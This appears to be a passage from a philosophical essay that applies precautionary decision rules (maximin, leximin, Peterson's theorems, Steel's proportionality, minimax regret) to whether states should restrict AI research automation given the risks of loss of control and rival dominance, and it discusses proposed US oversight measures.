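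This creates a dilemma for the principle. If people really do care little about what they give up, maximin is close to trivial, since they would spend $1 to remove a possible catastrophe without it. Relaxing the condition to allow expensive precautions makes the principle less trivial, but removes Rawls's reason for accepting it. Sunstein thinks most disputed policies are expensive. Even in Gardiner's climate case, a country that followed maximin strictly would probably face much higher energy prices, with more unemployment and poverty.

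Clarke similarly objects that the Rawlsian core principle covers far fewer cases than supporters of precaution want, mainly because of the second condition. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could give the whole world a secure supply of food. Opponents reply that the crops are unlikely to end hunger and that there are other ways to end it, not that they care little about it. Gardiner treats these replies as arguments that the second condition holds. Clarke finds this highly implausible, because opponents would not argue so hard about a goal they thought unimportant.

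Clarke is only partly right. The condition concerns gains above the guaranteed minimum, so if the world can end hunger by other means, the additional gain from modified crops may be small. But the claim that the crops are *unlikely* to end hunger is a judgement of probability, and someone who relies on it to dismiss the benefits cannot easily say that nobody knows enough to estimate the dangers. Similarly, a supporter of a cap on AI can argue that slower research would produce most of the same medicines later, but it is inconsistent to dismiss those medicines as improbable while refusing to put any probability on loss of control.

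The economist Jonathan Aldred's reading of the second condition fits AI better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred explains the condition through incommensurability, the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On this reading, people may care a great deal about longer lives and still refuse to accept permanent loss of control in exchange. *Justifying precautionary policies* (Aldred 2013) also argues that the conditions can compensate for each other, so a precaution needs less incommensurability when uncertainty is greater, and less uncertainty when incommensurability is greater. A state would then not have to show that either condition holds completely.

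Aldred's reading is plausible where a restriction only delays the gains. Getting cheaper goods five years late is a small loss compared with permanent loss of control, which could also take those goods away. But patients who die during the delay lose everything, and someone who holds that nothing can outweigh a human life must count their deaths as well as those that loss of control could cause. The best reply is that loss of control would endanger the same patients too, so restriction does not simply sacrifice them for other people's safety. That reply depends on the restriction reducing the danger.

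Incommensurability can also make maximin harder to use. The rule requires a ranking of the worst outcomes, and Clarke notes that people may have no rational way to compare extreme global warming with extreme famine, for example. A state may also be unable to compare permanent loss of control with permanent tyranny under a rival. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's proof against precautionary principles to such cases.

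### A minimum that people can accept

Loss of control easily meets the third condition, because people can hardly accept it as an outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a further requirement, which Rawls also discussed in 2001, that the minimum guaranteed by maximin must itself be acceptable. In Gardiner's example, that minimum is a slap on the wrist. If option B could instead end with the chooser losing both legs, B would still have the better worst outcome, but the choice would no longer be easy.

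The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's argument for climate precautions has an acceptable minimum. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, McKinnon compares the worst cases of two policies. If governments act and the action proves unnecessary, they have wasted money they could have put to better use, which McKinnon calls "Unnecessary Expenditure". If they do not act and the worst happens, the result is "Methane Nightmare", in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible.

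McKinnon gives two reasons for avoiding climate catastrophe whatever its probability. The first is a view of equality taken from Rawls, that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible, including groups in future generations. Money wasted on unnecessary precautions would leave the worst-off far better off than a ruined climate would. The second, which does not depend on this view of fair distribution, is that people must not impose on their descendants conditions that they could not accept themselves and that would make justice impossible.

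For AI, the first argument works reasonably well if all leading states restrict together. If the restriction proved needless, people would still receive the benefits, but later. Some would die waiting for treatment, so the name "Unnecessary Expenditure" would understate the harm, but most of humanity would be no worse off than it is now. A state that restricts alone cannot count on this. A rival's research could still lead to loss of control, or the rival could become dominant, which could also impose conditions that nobody would accept. McKinnon's second argument therefore counts against both racing and unilateral restriction.

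Loss of control and lasting dominance are both credible enough to meet the fourth condition, that threats must be realistic. But Clarke reports that Gardiner admits he has found no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. The fourth condition is also in some tension with the first because, as Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a rough judgement of its probability. The two conditions are compatible only if people can recognise trivial chances without being able to measure larger ones.

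### What maximin recommends in the example table

All three options in the example table score 0 when automation is dangerous and rivals race. Their worst outcomes are equal, so maximin ranks them equally.

An extension of the rule, called leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst if those are equal, and so on. Continuing has a second-worst outcome of 0, because it also leads to loss of control when automation is dangerous and rivals match restraint. The second-worst outcome is 20 for restricting alone (a rival's dominance) and 70 for restricting conditionally. Leximin therefore selects conditional restriction. Ignoring the last column, where the state's choice makes no difference, gives the same result.

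The next table lists each option's outcomes from worst to best, first under the original assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Continue | Restrict alone | Restrict only if rivals verifiably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0, 0, 90, 100 | 0, 20, 70, 70 | 0, 70, 70, 80 |
| Verification fails | 0, 0, 90, 100 | 0, 20, 70, 70 | 0, 20, 70, 70 |
| Rival dominance scores 0 | 0, 0, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 70, 70 | 0, 70, 70, 80 |
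| Restraint slows rivals | 0, 0, 90, 100 | 10, 20, 70, 70 | 10, 70, 70, 80 |

If verification fails, rivals can race in secret while the state believes they have restricted automation. The state then keeps its own restriction, and the conditional option has the same outcomes as restricting alone. Leximin still ranks both above continuing, because 20 is better than 0, but the state now risks a rival's dominance whichever form of restriction it chooses. Inspectors could also mistakenly report cheating. The state would then resume automation for no reason, and if automation was dangerous, it would cause a loss of control that everyone had been ready to prevent.

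Someone who thinks that a tyranny with advanced AI would be permanent and as bad as loss of control would score a rival's dominance at 0. Conditional restriction remains the best option, because it never leads to dominance when verification works. Restricting alone and continuing now each have two outcomes of 0, so the choice between them depends on the third-worst outcome, where continuing scores 90 and restricting alone scores 70. This is a weak reason to continue, because it depends on differences among good outcomes, and under Rawls's second condition people are supposed to care little about those. If verification also fails, continuing beats both kinds of restriction.

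The last change makes the tie-breaker unnecessary for the choice between continuing and restricting. If rivals depend on copying the leader's models, restraint might slow them down, even if the state restricts only while it finds out what they are doing. Loss of control might then come later, after people have had time to prepare. If that raises the score in the last column to 10 for both kinds of restriction, their worst outcome is better than that of continuing, and maximin favours restriction. A rise to only 0.1 would be enough, because maximin depends only on the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. Leximin then favours the conditional option over restricting alone, by 70 to 20.

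A minimum of 10 can hardly count as acceptable, because it is worse than living under a dominant rival, which scores 20. The original minimum of 0 is clearly unacceptable. Maximin or leximin can rank the options for a state that might face a race, but the conditions that would justify relying on either rule do not all hold. They come much closer to holding if the state knows that its rivals would match its restraint. Restricting then guarantees 70, while continuing offers an extra 30 points but risks a fall to 0. The Rawlsian core principle therefore supports a joint restriction much more strongly than one that a single state adopts without knowing what others will do.

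### How much a better worst case is worth

Sunstein proposes deciding when to follow maximin by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by preventing it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but much less so if it is a minor inconvenience and 15 is far better than 10. Answering Sunstein's questions requires a rough idea of the distances between outcomes, but not their probabilities.

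In the example table, a joint restriction gives up 30 points of possible gain to prevent a worst case that is 70 points worse. The case for restricting alone is weaker. Even without the last column, its worst outcome is only 20 points better than that of continuing, and it gives up 70 points when automation is safe and rivals race. For someone who regards a rival's dominance as almost as bad as loss of control, the 20-point advantage would nearly disappear, and the choice would resemble the one between −5 and −6.

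Maximin can also use up resources needed for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces several possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser but still extremely bad dangers, some of them 90% likely. Removing any one of them is expensive. A society that follows maximin would remove the catastrophes first, and after removing even one it may have no money left for the dangers that are 90% likely. A government that spent its whole security budget on preventing loss of control could likewise neglect the cyberattacks that its hospitals already face.

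Many people seem to prefer a compromise between maximising average income and maximising the income of the worst-off. In experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer that Sunstein cites, most participants rejected both rules and wanted to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society would treat dangers in a similar way. In the example table, however, no option can guarantee a minimum above 0 unless the state can rule out the last column.

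Sunstein's final position is more cautious about AI than the objections might suggest. Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait for more information, and names AI as an example. If people then take too many precautions, "so be it". This goes beyond Rawls's conditions, since Sunstein also believes that preventing AI's worst cases would sacrifice enormous gains. The position rests on a judgement about which mistake is more tolerable, and it is most convincing for measures that do reduce the danger. A state that restricts AI alone while its rivals race may bear the burden of a strong measure without getting the protection.

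### Thalos's claim that precaution has no core

A principle that covers only a few cases may still be valuable if it captures what precaution essentially is. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, denies that any single rule can do this. Drawing on navigation, Thalos argues that precaution consists of many separate things, each suited to a different stage between meeting a problem and resolving it. A ship's crew, for example, may study a chart before leaving port, keep a lookout at sea and turn away from a rock when they see one. These are all precautions, but they can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. Thalos therefore rejects Gardiner's attempt to place the core principle in the middle of such a scale.

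A defender can answer that Gardiner claimed only to match people's intuitions about some core cases, not to describe every careful practice. The criticism still identifies a limit, because maximin applies only once a state has a list of options and outcomes. Much of the useful work on AI comes earlier, when officials are trying to find out how much research companies have automated and what their rivals are doing. A reporting rule helps with that, but it doesn't improve a policy's maximin score in the example table, because the worst outcome, in which automation is dangerous and rivals race, is 0 whatever officials learn from the reports.

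## Two tests of consistency: Peterson's proof and Steel's requirement

Critics who call a precautionary principle "incoherent" may have either of two faults in mind. The logical fault is that someone who follows the principle may have to break an ordinary rule of rational preference. The practical fault, which is Sunstein's complaint about the strong version, is that the principle may rule out the same measure it recommends. A principle can have one fault without the other. For example, a rule to choose whichever option is least likely to end in catastrophe never rules out the option it recommends, but it is the kind of rule that Peterson's proof applies to.

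### Peterson's principle and conditions

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argued that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. This claim goes much further than Peterson's earlier rule for deleting dangerous options. An outcome counts as "fatal" if it is bad enough to pass a threshold, so loss of control can count even if no one dies. Peterson assumes that the decision-maker has no numerical probabilities but can judge that one outcome is more likely than another.

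Peterson proved two theorems. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, concentrates on the second as the more powerful. It starts from a principle that Peterson considered too weak for any advocate of precaution to reject. If one option is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the decision-maker should prefer the other, provided that:

1. the two fatal outcomes are equally undesirable;
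2. neither is negligibly unlikely;
3. the rejected option is *sufficiently* more likely to lead to a fatal outcome than the preferred one.

Peterson did not define "sufficiently". The theorem shows that this principle conflicts with three conditions on rational preference taken together.

The first condition is dominance, which means that a rational person does not prefer one option to another whose outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world. The strong version with a high standard of proof violates this condition, and the example table shows this without Peterson's theorem. In the table, that version ranks restricting alone above conditional restriction, which scores at least as well in every column.

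Total order requires preferences to be complete, asymmetric and transitive. Preferences are complete if the decision-maker can compare any two options, asymmetric if preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A, and transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Stewart points out that Peterson's proof also allows ties, so the condition amounts to a complete ranking in which two options may share a place.

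The last is the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this theorem. Suppose a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a strictly better non-fatal outcome, which is a change for the worse. Under the condition, some non-negligible decrease in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly offset that change. Peterson justifies this on the grounds that both the likelihood and the desirability of an outcome matter to some extent.

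### The contradiction in a small example

Peterson's proof uses only comparisons of likelihood, but invented percentages make the conflict easier to see. Suppose a state has two plans for automating AI research, with the same three possible outcomes and the values from the example table.

| Plan | Early benefits (100) | Later benefits (70) | Loss of control (0) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast | 50% | 40% | 10% |
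| Careful | 36% | 60% | 4% |

The careful plan makes loss of control less likely than the fast plan does, which is better. It also makes later benefits more likely relative to early ones, which is worse. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the danger exactly balances the delay. Suppose a reduction from 10% to 4% does so, as it would for someone who went by expected value, since both plans have an expected value of 78. This person is indifferent between the two plans.

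Peterson's principle requires the person to prefer the careful plan, because the fatal outcome is the same in both plans, neither 10% nor 4% is negligible, and 10% is surely "sufficiently" more than 4%. But nobody can be indifferent between two plans and prefer one of them, so the person has to give up either the principle or the condition.

This short version of the argument uses neither dominance nor a complete ranking of all options, and Stewart proved that the conflict survives without them. Stewart also replaced the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one that does not require exact balance. It requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, where exactly one outcome is catastrophic, none is negligibly unlikely, and the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still an acceptable choice.

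Peterson's other theorem concerns a stronger principle, which also ranks two options equally if they are equally likely to have a fatal outcome. Suppose a state counts both loss of control and a rival's dominance as fatal, but thinks loss of control is worse. One policy has a 3% chance of loss of control and a 7% chance of dominance, and a second has these chances reversed. Each has a 10% chance of a fatal outcome, so the principle ranks them equally. Yet the first is plainly better, because the worse outcome is less likely. As Stewart acknowledges, a defender of the precautionary principle can easily avoid this problem by using other considerations to choose between options that are equally likely to be fatal.

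### Whether catastrophe can be traded against benefits

Boyer-Kassem's main objection is that someone can accept precaution without accepting the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself described the intuition behind the principle as the idea that "some outcomes are so bad that they ought to be avoided", however large the potential benefit. The Archimedean condition conflicts with this intuition because it assumes that some ordinary benefit could compensate for a catastrophe.

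Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintained that all the objections could be answered. But according to Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Peterson conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with precaution. Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. Whether to accept the condition then depends on how people value different kinds of outcome, and rejecting it is not irrational.

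That is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it commits the defender to a demanding view. Suppose one plan has a 4% chance of loss of control, a 95% chance of early benefits and a 1% chance of later ones. Another has a 2% chance of loss of control, a 1% chance of early benefits and a 97% chance of later ones. If 4% counts as sufficiently more than 2%, a state that follows Peterson's principle must choose the second plan, however much the early benefits are worth. If 2% counts as sufficiently more than 1%, the state must accept a similar delay to reduce the risk to 1%, and so on until the remaining danger is negligible.

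Some people would accept this to avoid permanent loss of control. A government willing to accept even one small increase in the danger for a very large benefit would not accept it, and under Stewart's theorem that single exception is enough for a contradiction. Steel had objected that any answer to what reduction in danger would "precisely" offset a loss of benefits is arbitrary. This objection does not affect Stewart's result, because the contradiction does not depend on a precise offset.

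### The leaking reactor

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's principle misrepresents precaution because it compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each option. In the example, a nuclear power plant is leaking, and a repair team can take action X or action Y, either of which may stop the leak or kill the team. The security service does not know which of several states the plant is in.

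In a numerical example, the plant has a 70% chance of being in a state where both actions are safe, a 10% chance of being in a state where only Y kills the team, and about a 4% chance of being in each of five states where only X does. Y is therefore fatal with a probability of 10% and X with a probability of about 20%, so any cautious person would choose Y. Peterson's principle recommends X, because the single state in which Y is fatal (10%) is more likely than any single state in which X is (about 4%).

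If the five states are merged into one with a 20% probability, the principle recommends Y instead, so its recommendation depends on how someone describes the plant. Peterson replied that the merged description is better, but Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson did not explain why. The separate states might correspond to explosions in different pieces of equipment, and there may be no good reason to treat them as one.

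Stewart's version of the principle removes this difficulty. It applies only when each option has exactly one catastrophic outcome, and it counts together all the states that lead to that outcome, so it recommends Y under both descriptions. The reactor example therefore shows that Peterson's wording fails, but the conflict between precaution and trade-offs remains.

Peterson was also wrong to think that every sensible version implies the principle. The Rawlsian core principle does not imply it, because maximin ignores likelihood. The weak version does not either, because it does not rank options.

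### How much the proof assumes people know

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from Randall, that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome, rank them all and estimate at least their relative likelihood. These are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, in which scientists estimate the risks and officials weigh them. Precaution is meant for cases where such conditions are missing, so it is unsurprising that it does badly when they hold.

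Boyer-Kassem makes a similar point about ignorance. Three of the theorem's four premises compare outcomes, so they cannot apply to outcomes nobody has thought of. Stirling and Gee, who write on precaution, think the principle matters most when such outcomes exist. Few people expected refrigerant gases to damage the ozone layer, for example, or a cattle disease to cause a fatal brain disease in humans.

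Peterson replied that the theorem assumes only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes and their likelihoods, and nothing about what the decision-maker knows. Boyer-Kassem largely accepted this, except where outcomes could not be compared however much anyone learned. Peterson's reply is logically sound, but it doesn't answer Randall's practical point that a rule may be useful to someone who lacks information, even if a better-informed person would have reason to replace it.

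Stewart doubts that a precautionary principle has any interesting use without at least a provisional list of outcomes. People can already name the main outcomes of AI research automation, but they don't agree on how likely those outcomes are. If nobody can say whether continuing or restricting unilaterally is more likely to end in catastrophe, Peterson's principle gives no recommendation, so it cannot contradict anything. Peterson's proof matters more when it is clear which option is more likely to end in catastrophe, as in the choice between running the same experiment in an isolated computing cluster and running it on the open internet.

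Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to belief. On this view, officials should aim for beliefs that are likely to protect people, even if those beliefs are somewhat less accurate. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* bases this view partly on a preference for false alarms over missed dangers and a requirement to consider all expert views. An official who followed this advice would take warnings about loss of control seriously even if most experts did not share them. The official would have to treat warnings about rivals the same way, and would still need another rule for deciding what to do.

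### Steel's requirement of consistency

Steel addresses the practical fault, in which a principle both recommends and condemns the same measure. A popular remedy is to ignore threats when the evidence for them falls below a fixed minimum. Steel thinks this is inadequate, because the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm also meets that minimum.

Steel also does not think officials can avoid the problem by considering one danger at a time. Sandin had suggested that a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, so the possible spread of resistant bacteria is not part of that decision. Steel answers that starting the discussion with one harm is not a good reason to leave out another that is plausible and significant.

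Steel also rejects the argument that a government's duty not to harm people outweighs its duty to do good. When a government regulates, any harm the regulation causes falls under the duty not to harm, while protecting the public from a company falls under the weaker duty to do good. The argument would therefore count against most regulation.

Steel's own solution is proportionality, the idea that the strength of a precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is. It has two parts:

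- *Consistency*: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass this test, decision-makers should prefer the less costly.

A "version" is a combination of harm condition, evidence condition and precaution. One of Steel's versions calls for phasing out or severely restricting an activity if it could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Climate change meets both conditions, since Steel argues that many millions of people could suffer severely. A carbon tax might reduce the world's economic output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, but Steel finds little basis for thinking it would cause an economic catastrophe. This version therefore recommends the tax without also advising against it.

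By contrast, if no version of the precautionary principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle could not justify it. Steel uses this example to show how the test would limit appeals to precaution in favour of pre-emptive war. A war meant to prevent mass killing can also cause it, and a government that acts on slender evidence of the first danger must also consider equally slender evidence of the second.

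The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's two-step procedure for choosing a version of the principle. Decision-makers first choose a safety target and define the harm condition as failure to meet it. They then choose the least demanding evidence condition that yields a consistent version. Requiring more evidence than consistency demands would delay protection without good reason, and Steel's meta-principle forbids using uncertainty to justify such a delay.

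### A target for AI research automation

Suppose a state aims to avoid any catastrophe from which society could never recover. Losing control of AI and permanent dominance by a rival would both count as such catastrophes. Delayed medicines would count only as a drawback when officials compare measures for efficiency.

The least demanding evidence condition is bare possibility, and no measure passes under it, for the same reason that Manson's catastrophe principle fails. At the other extreme, the state could require proof of the whole catastrophe, including its permanence. No precaution would then contradict itself, but none would be taken either, because neither loss of control nor permanent dominance has ever happened.

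Shue's standard falls between the two. It requires a plausible mechanism whose conditions are building up, and loss of control through AI acceleration meets this requirement. For each precaution, we must also ask whether the countervailing risk it creates meets the same standard.

| Precaution | Countervailing risk of catastrophe | Plausible mechanism? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt by one state | A rival overtakes and becomes permanently dominant | Yes | No |
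| Verified joint cap | A rival cheats in secret and becomes permanently dominant | Only if cheating could succeed before inspectors found it | Yes, with good verification |
| Short delay within an existing lead | The delay uses up the lead | No, if the total delay is well below the lead | Yes |
| Evaluators inside companies | Leaked secrets help a rival become permanently dominant | No | Yes |

A halt by one state fails the consistency test because the risk it creates is about as well supported as the threat it addresses. A rival could overtake that state during an open-ended halt. It is doubtful that the rival's lead would be permanent, but it is just as doubtful that a loss of control would be. An evidence condition strict enough to exclude one danger would therefore normally exclude the other.

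Racing ahead fails Steel's test for the same reason. If a state speeds up its own automation as a precaution against a rival's dominance, the countervailing risk is loss of control, which has a plausible mechanism. The test therefore rules out both the unilateral halt and the race as precautions against catastrophe. The state still can't carry on as before, because its version of the principle requires some protection against loss of control. Officials have to look for a measure that passes the test.

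A joint cap can pass if verification is good enough. Suppose a cheating state would need a year to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors would discover the cheating within three months. The other states would then have at least nine months to respond, so the account of how cheating leads to dominance would be incomplete. If discovery took 14 months, the account would be complete and the cap would fail. Inspectors can detect large data centres more easily than better algorithms, so a cap that relies on limiting computing power is easier to defend than one that relies on limiting ideas.

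A short delay passes only if it leaves most of the lead intact. Suppose the lead is four months, the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 14-day wait for each new model would use up less than a third of it, and a 60-day wait would use up all of it if the rival did not slow down. Officials must also add delays together. If four rules each used up as much of the lead as the 14-day wait, each would pass on its own, but together they would exhaust the lead.

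Evaluators inside companies pose a smaller danger. An evaluator could steal a company's models for a rival, but so could many of the company's employees. The theft might let the rival catch up, but the rival would still need to get well ahead and make its lead permanent. Evaluators could also approve a dangerous system by mistake, but the company would probably have used that system anyway without an evaluation.

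Efficiency makes sense only for choosing among measures that protect people to a similar degree, since it would otherwise favour whichever precaution did least. Of the measures that pass, placing evaluators in companies is probably the cheapest, so we would always choose it if we read efficiency literally, even though an evaluator who finds a danger but has no power to stop the work does not prevent loss of control.

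### The SAFE AI Act and the White House accord

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, combines several of these measures. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

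The evaluators pass Steel's test, and so does liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful without fixing their speed. The power to limit the growth of capabilities is harder to assess, because officials could use it to delay that growth by a few weeks or to nearly halt it. A limit on American companies alone would pass only while it left them enough of their lead. The draft would be easier to defend under Steel's test if it required officials to estimate that lead before using the power and to review the limit as the estimate changed.

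The draft also has a timing problem. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the dangerous swarm of agents that Amodei fears could appear before then. The consistency test does not detect this problem, because a measure can be consistent and still start too late. Steel's meta-principle does not clearly forbid the delay either, because a government may need time to hire evaluators even when nobody is asking for more proof.

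The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding but starts sooner. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and its commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

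Audits of this kind easily pass the consistency test, since they hardly slow research and so give rivals almost no advantage. They also cost less than a staff of government evaluators, but they may not protect people as well. An auditor can check that a company follows its own procedures, but a company that hires its auditor may be able to replace one who is too critical, unless the new standards prevent it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work for a government that could block a model. The accord is therefore the efficient choice only for someone who thinks voluntary audits would be enough.

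### Whether the test compares likelihoods after all

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where people cannot say how likely the dangers are. But to conclude that a delay passes the test and a halt fails it, officials must judge one countervailing risk more credible than another. A critic could object that this is comparing likelihoods under another name, and that an honest official would put numbers on them and do a cost-benefit analysis.

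Steel could reply that sorting threats into those with a plausible mechanism and those without one takes much less knowledge than calculating an expected value. An official who doesn't know whether the chance of loss of control is 5% or 50% can still see that a 14-day wait leaves most of a four-month lead in place. The reply is convincing where the difference is that clear, but less so for a joint cap, where the answer depends on how soon inspectors would probably discover cheating.

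*On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, by Carter and Peterson, presents a puzzle that makes the comparison harder still. Suppose people know for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and have weak evidence that another has an 80% chance of doing so. It is unclear which case for restriction is better supported, because an evidence condition can measure either the probability of harm or the strength of the evidence for that probability. "Plausible mechanism" doesn't specify which, so two officials could both apply it correctly and still disagree about whether a well-documented risk should take priority over a more probable but poorly documented one.

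### Whether officials can tune the answer

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a largely admiring review of Steel's book, objects that proportionality gives "scant guidance" because the harm and evidence conditions can be set in countless ways, which can lead to very different measures that are all proportional. Munthe adds that consistency tests whether a principle can justify a particular precaution, not whether the principle itself is justified. A principle that banned everything would have no use in practice, but Steel's test would not show that it was wrong.

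Two officials can follow this procedure and reach opposite conclusions by choosing different targets. One who wants a halt can define the target as keeping control of AI systems. The halt may then pass, because a rival's dominance does not count as a failure if the rival keeps its own systems under control. An official who wants to race can define the target as avoiding foreign domination, in which case losing control of the state's own AI does not count and acceleration may pass.

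Carter and Peterson describe a related problem with demanding less evidence when the harm is more severe. A regulator may consider the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species severe while a construction company does not, so someone has to decide whose view sets the standard. An American official may think that permanent Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as loss of control. A citizen of a third country might see little difference between Chinese and American dominance, and so demand much better evidence before accepting a dangerous race to prevent either.

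Steel would probably reply that the order of the two steps limits this freedom. Officials choose the target before they look at the evidence condition, and must then take the least demanding condition that passes, so they cannot pick a stricter one to protect a favoured company. They must also apply the same harm condition to the precaution as to the original threat, so a target broad enough to include a permanent catastrophe caused by the threat will usually include one caused by the precaution, and vice versa.

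This prevents some manipulation but cannot show which target is right. Munthe argues that choosing the right target requires an ethical theory of risk, which Steel tries to do without. For AI, the two narrow targets are hard to defend in public, because few people would call a policy safe if it preserved human control under a permanent foreign tyranny, or kept a country independent until its own AI systems escaped control. Most people want to avoid both outcomes. If the target is to avoid both, neither the halt by one state nor the race passes Steel's test.

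## Regret, expected value and risk aversion compared with the worst-case rule

When several measures pass Steel's test, his preference for the least costly one settles the choice only if they protect people about equally well. Otherwise the state has to weigh one danger against another. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) suggest in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that principles against catastrophe are attractive because they seem to let a state skip that weighing. A state can skip it when the precaution is cheap and safe. They argue that this isn't possible for climate policy, because nobody knows in enough detail how to run the world's energy system without carbon, and trying carries serious risks too. Restricting AI research automation raises the same problem. If a state has to weigh dangers anyway, an ordinary decision rule might be enough, without a special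 precautionary principle.

### Minimax regret and the dying lake

Minimax regret, one of the rules Steel's meta-principle permits, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the gap between its result and the best result any available option would have produced. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but minimax regret needs numerical values to measure the size of these gaps.

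In *The Limits of Precaution* (1997), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treated maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. His example, as retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. People can add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the iron will save the lake, the lake will recover either way, or it will die either way. The lake's death is valued at −12, and the iron's harm to animals that drink the water at −5.

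| Option | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Adding iron produces regrets of 0, 5 and 5, and doing nothing produces 7, 0 and 0. Minimax regret therefore favors adding iron, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Maximin favors doing nothing, whose worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron.

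The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke (1993), in *Natural resource management and the Precautionary Principle*, preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson replied that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, and that in the lake example only the iron could lead to a dead lake and sick animals.

In *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change* (2008), Harry Clarke (not the Clarke who criticised research bans) later showed how much this difference matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost *L* and a precaution costs *C*, and the precaution may prove effective, unnecessary or useless. The worst result of acting is to pay for the precaution and still suffer the catastrophe, so maximin rejects any precaution that might fail, however cheap. Under minimax regret, acting risks wasting *C*, while not acting risks losing the *L* −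 *C* that the precaution would have saved. The rule therefore favours acting whenever *L* is more than twice *C*. The iron example narrowly meets this condition, since 12 is more than twice 5.

This result is a serious problem for Hansson's view. A homeowner who followed maximin would not buy a fire extinguisher that might fail, because the worst case would then be a burnt house plus the money wasted on the extinguisher, and few people would call that choice cautious. Hansson did recognise other limits to maximin, including that decisions that are each cautious can add up to recklessness overall. An arms race can start this way, when each state speeds up to avoid its own worst case.

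*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases. Climate researchers use both. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to find a policy that performs tolerably whichever climate model is right.

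### Regrets in the example table

The best available results in the example table's four columns are 100, 90, 70 and 0. An option's regret in each column is that column's best result minus the option's score.

| Option | Safe, rivals match restraint | Safe, rivals race | Dangerous, rivals match restraint | Dangerous, rivals race | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
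| Restrict alone | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Restrict only if rivals verifiably do | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Conditional restriction has by far the smallest maximum regret, the 30 points lost to delay if automation was safe all along. The last column, which caused a three-way tie under maximin, has no effect here because no choice would have done better.

If verification fails, conditional restriction has the same results as restricting alone, and all three options tie at 70. The tie depends on scoring a rival's dominance at exactly 20. If dominance scored 30, the largest regret from restricting would fall to 60 and the rule would favour restriction. If it scored 10, that regret would rise to 80 and the rule would favour continuing. A state without reliable verification therefore can't use minimax regret until it has decided fairly precisely how bad a rival's dominance would be.

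Minimax regret is less sensitive than maximin to small changes in the values. Suppose a state that continues gets a few good years before it loses control. Continuing then scores 1 instead of 0 in both dangerous columns, while a failed restriction uses up those years and still scores 0. Maximin now favours continuing, because its worst outcome is one point better. The largest regrets hardly change, at 69, 70 and 30, so minimax regret still favours conditional restriction.

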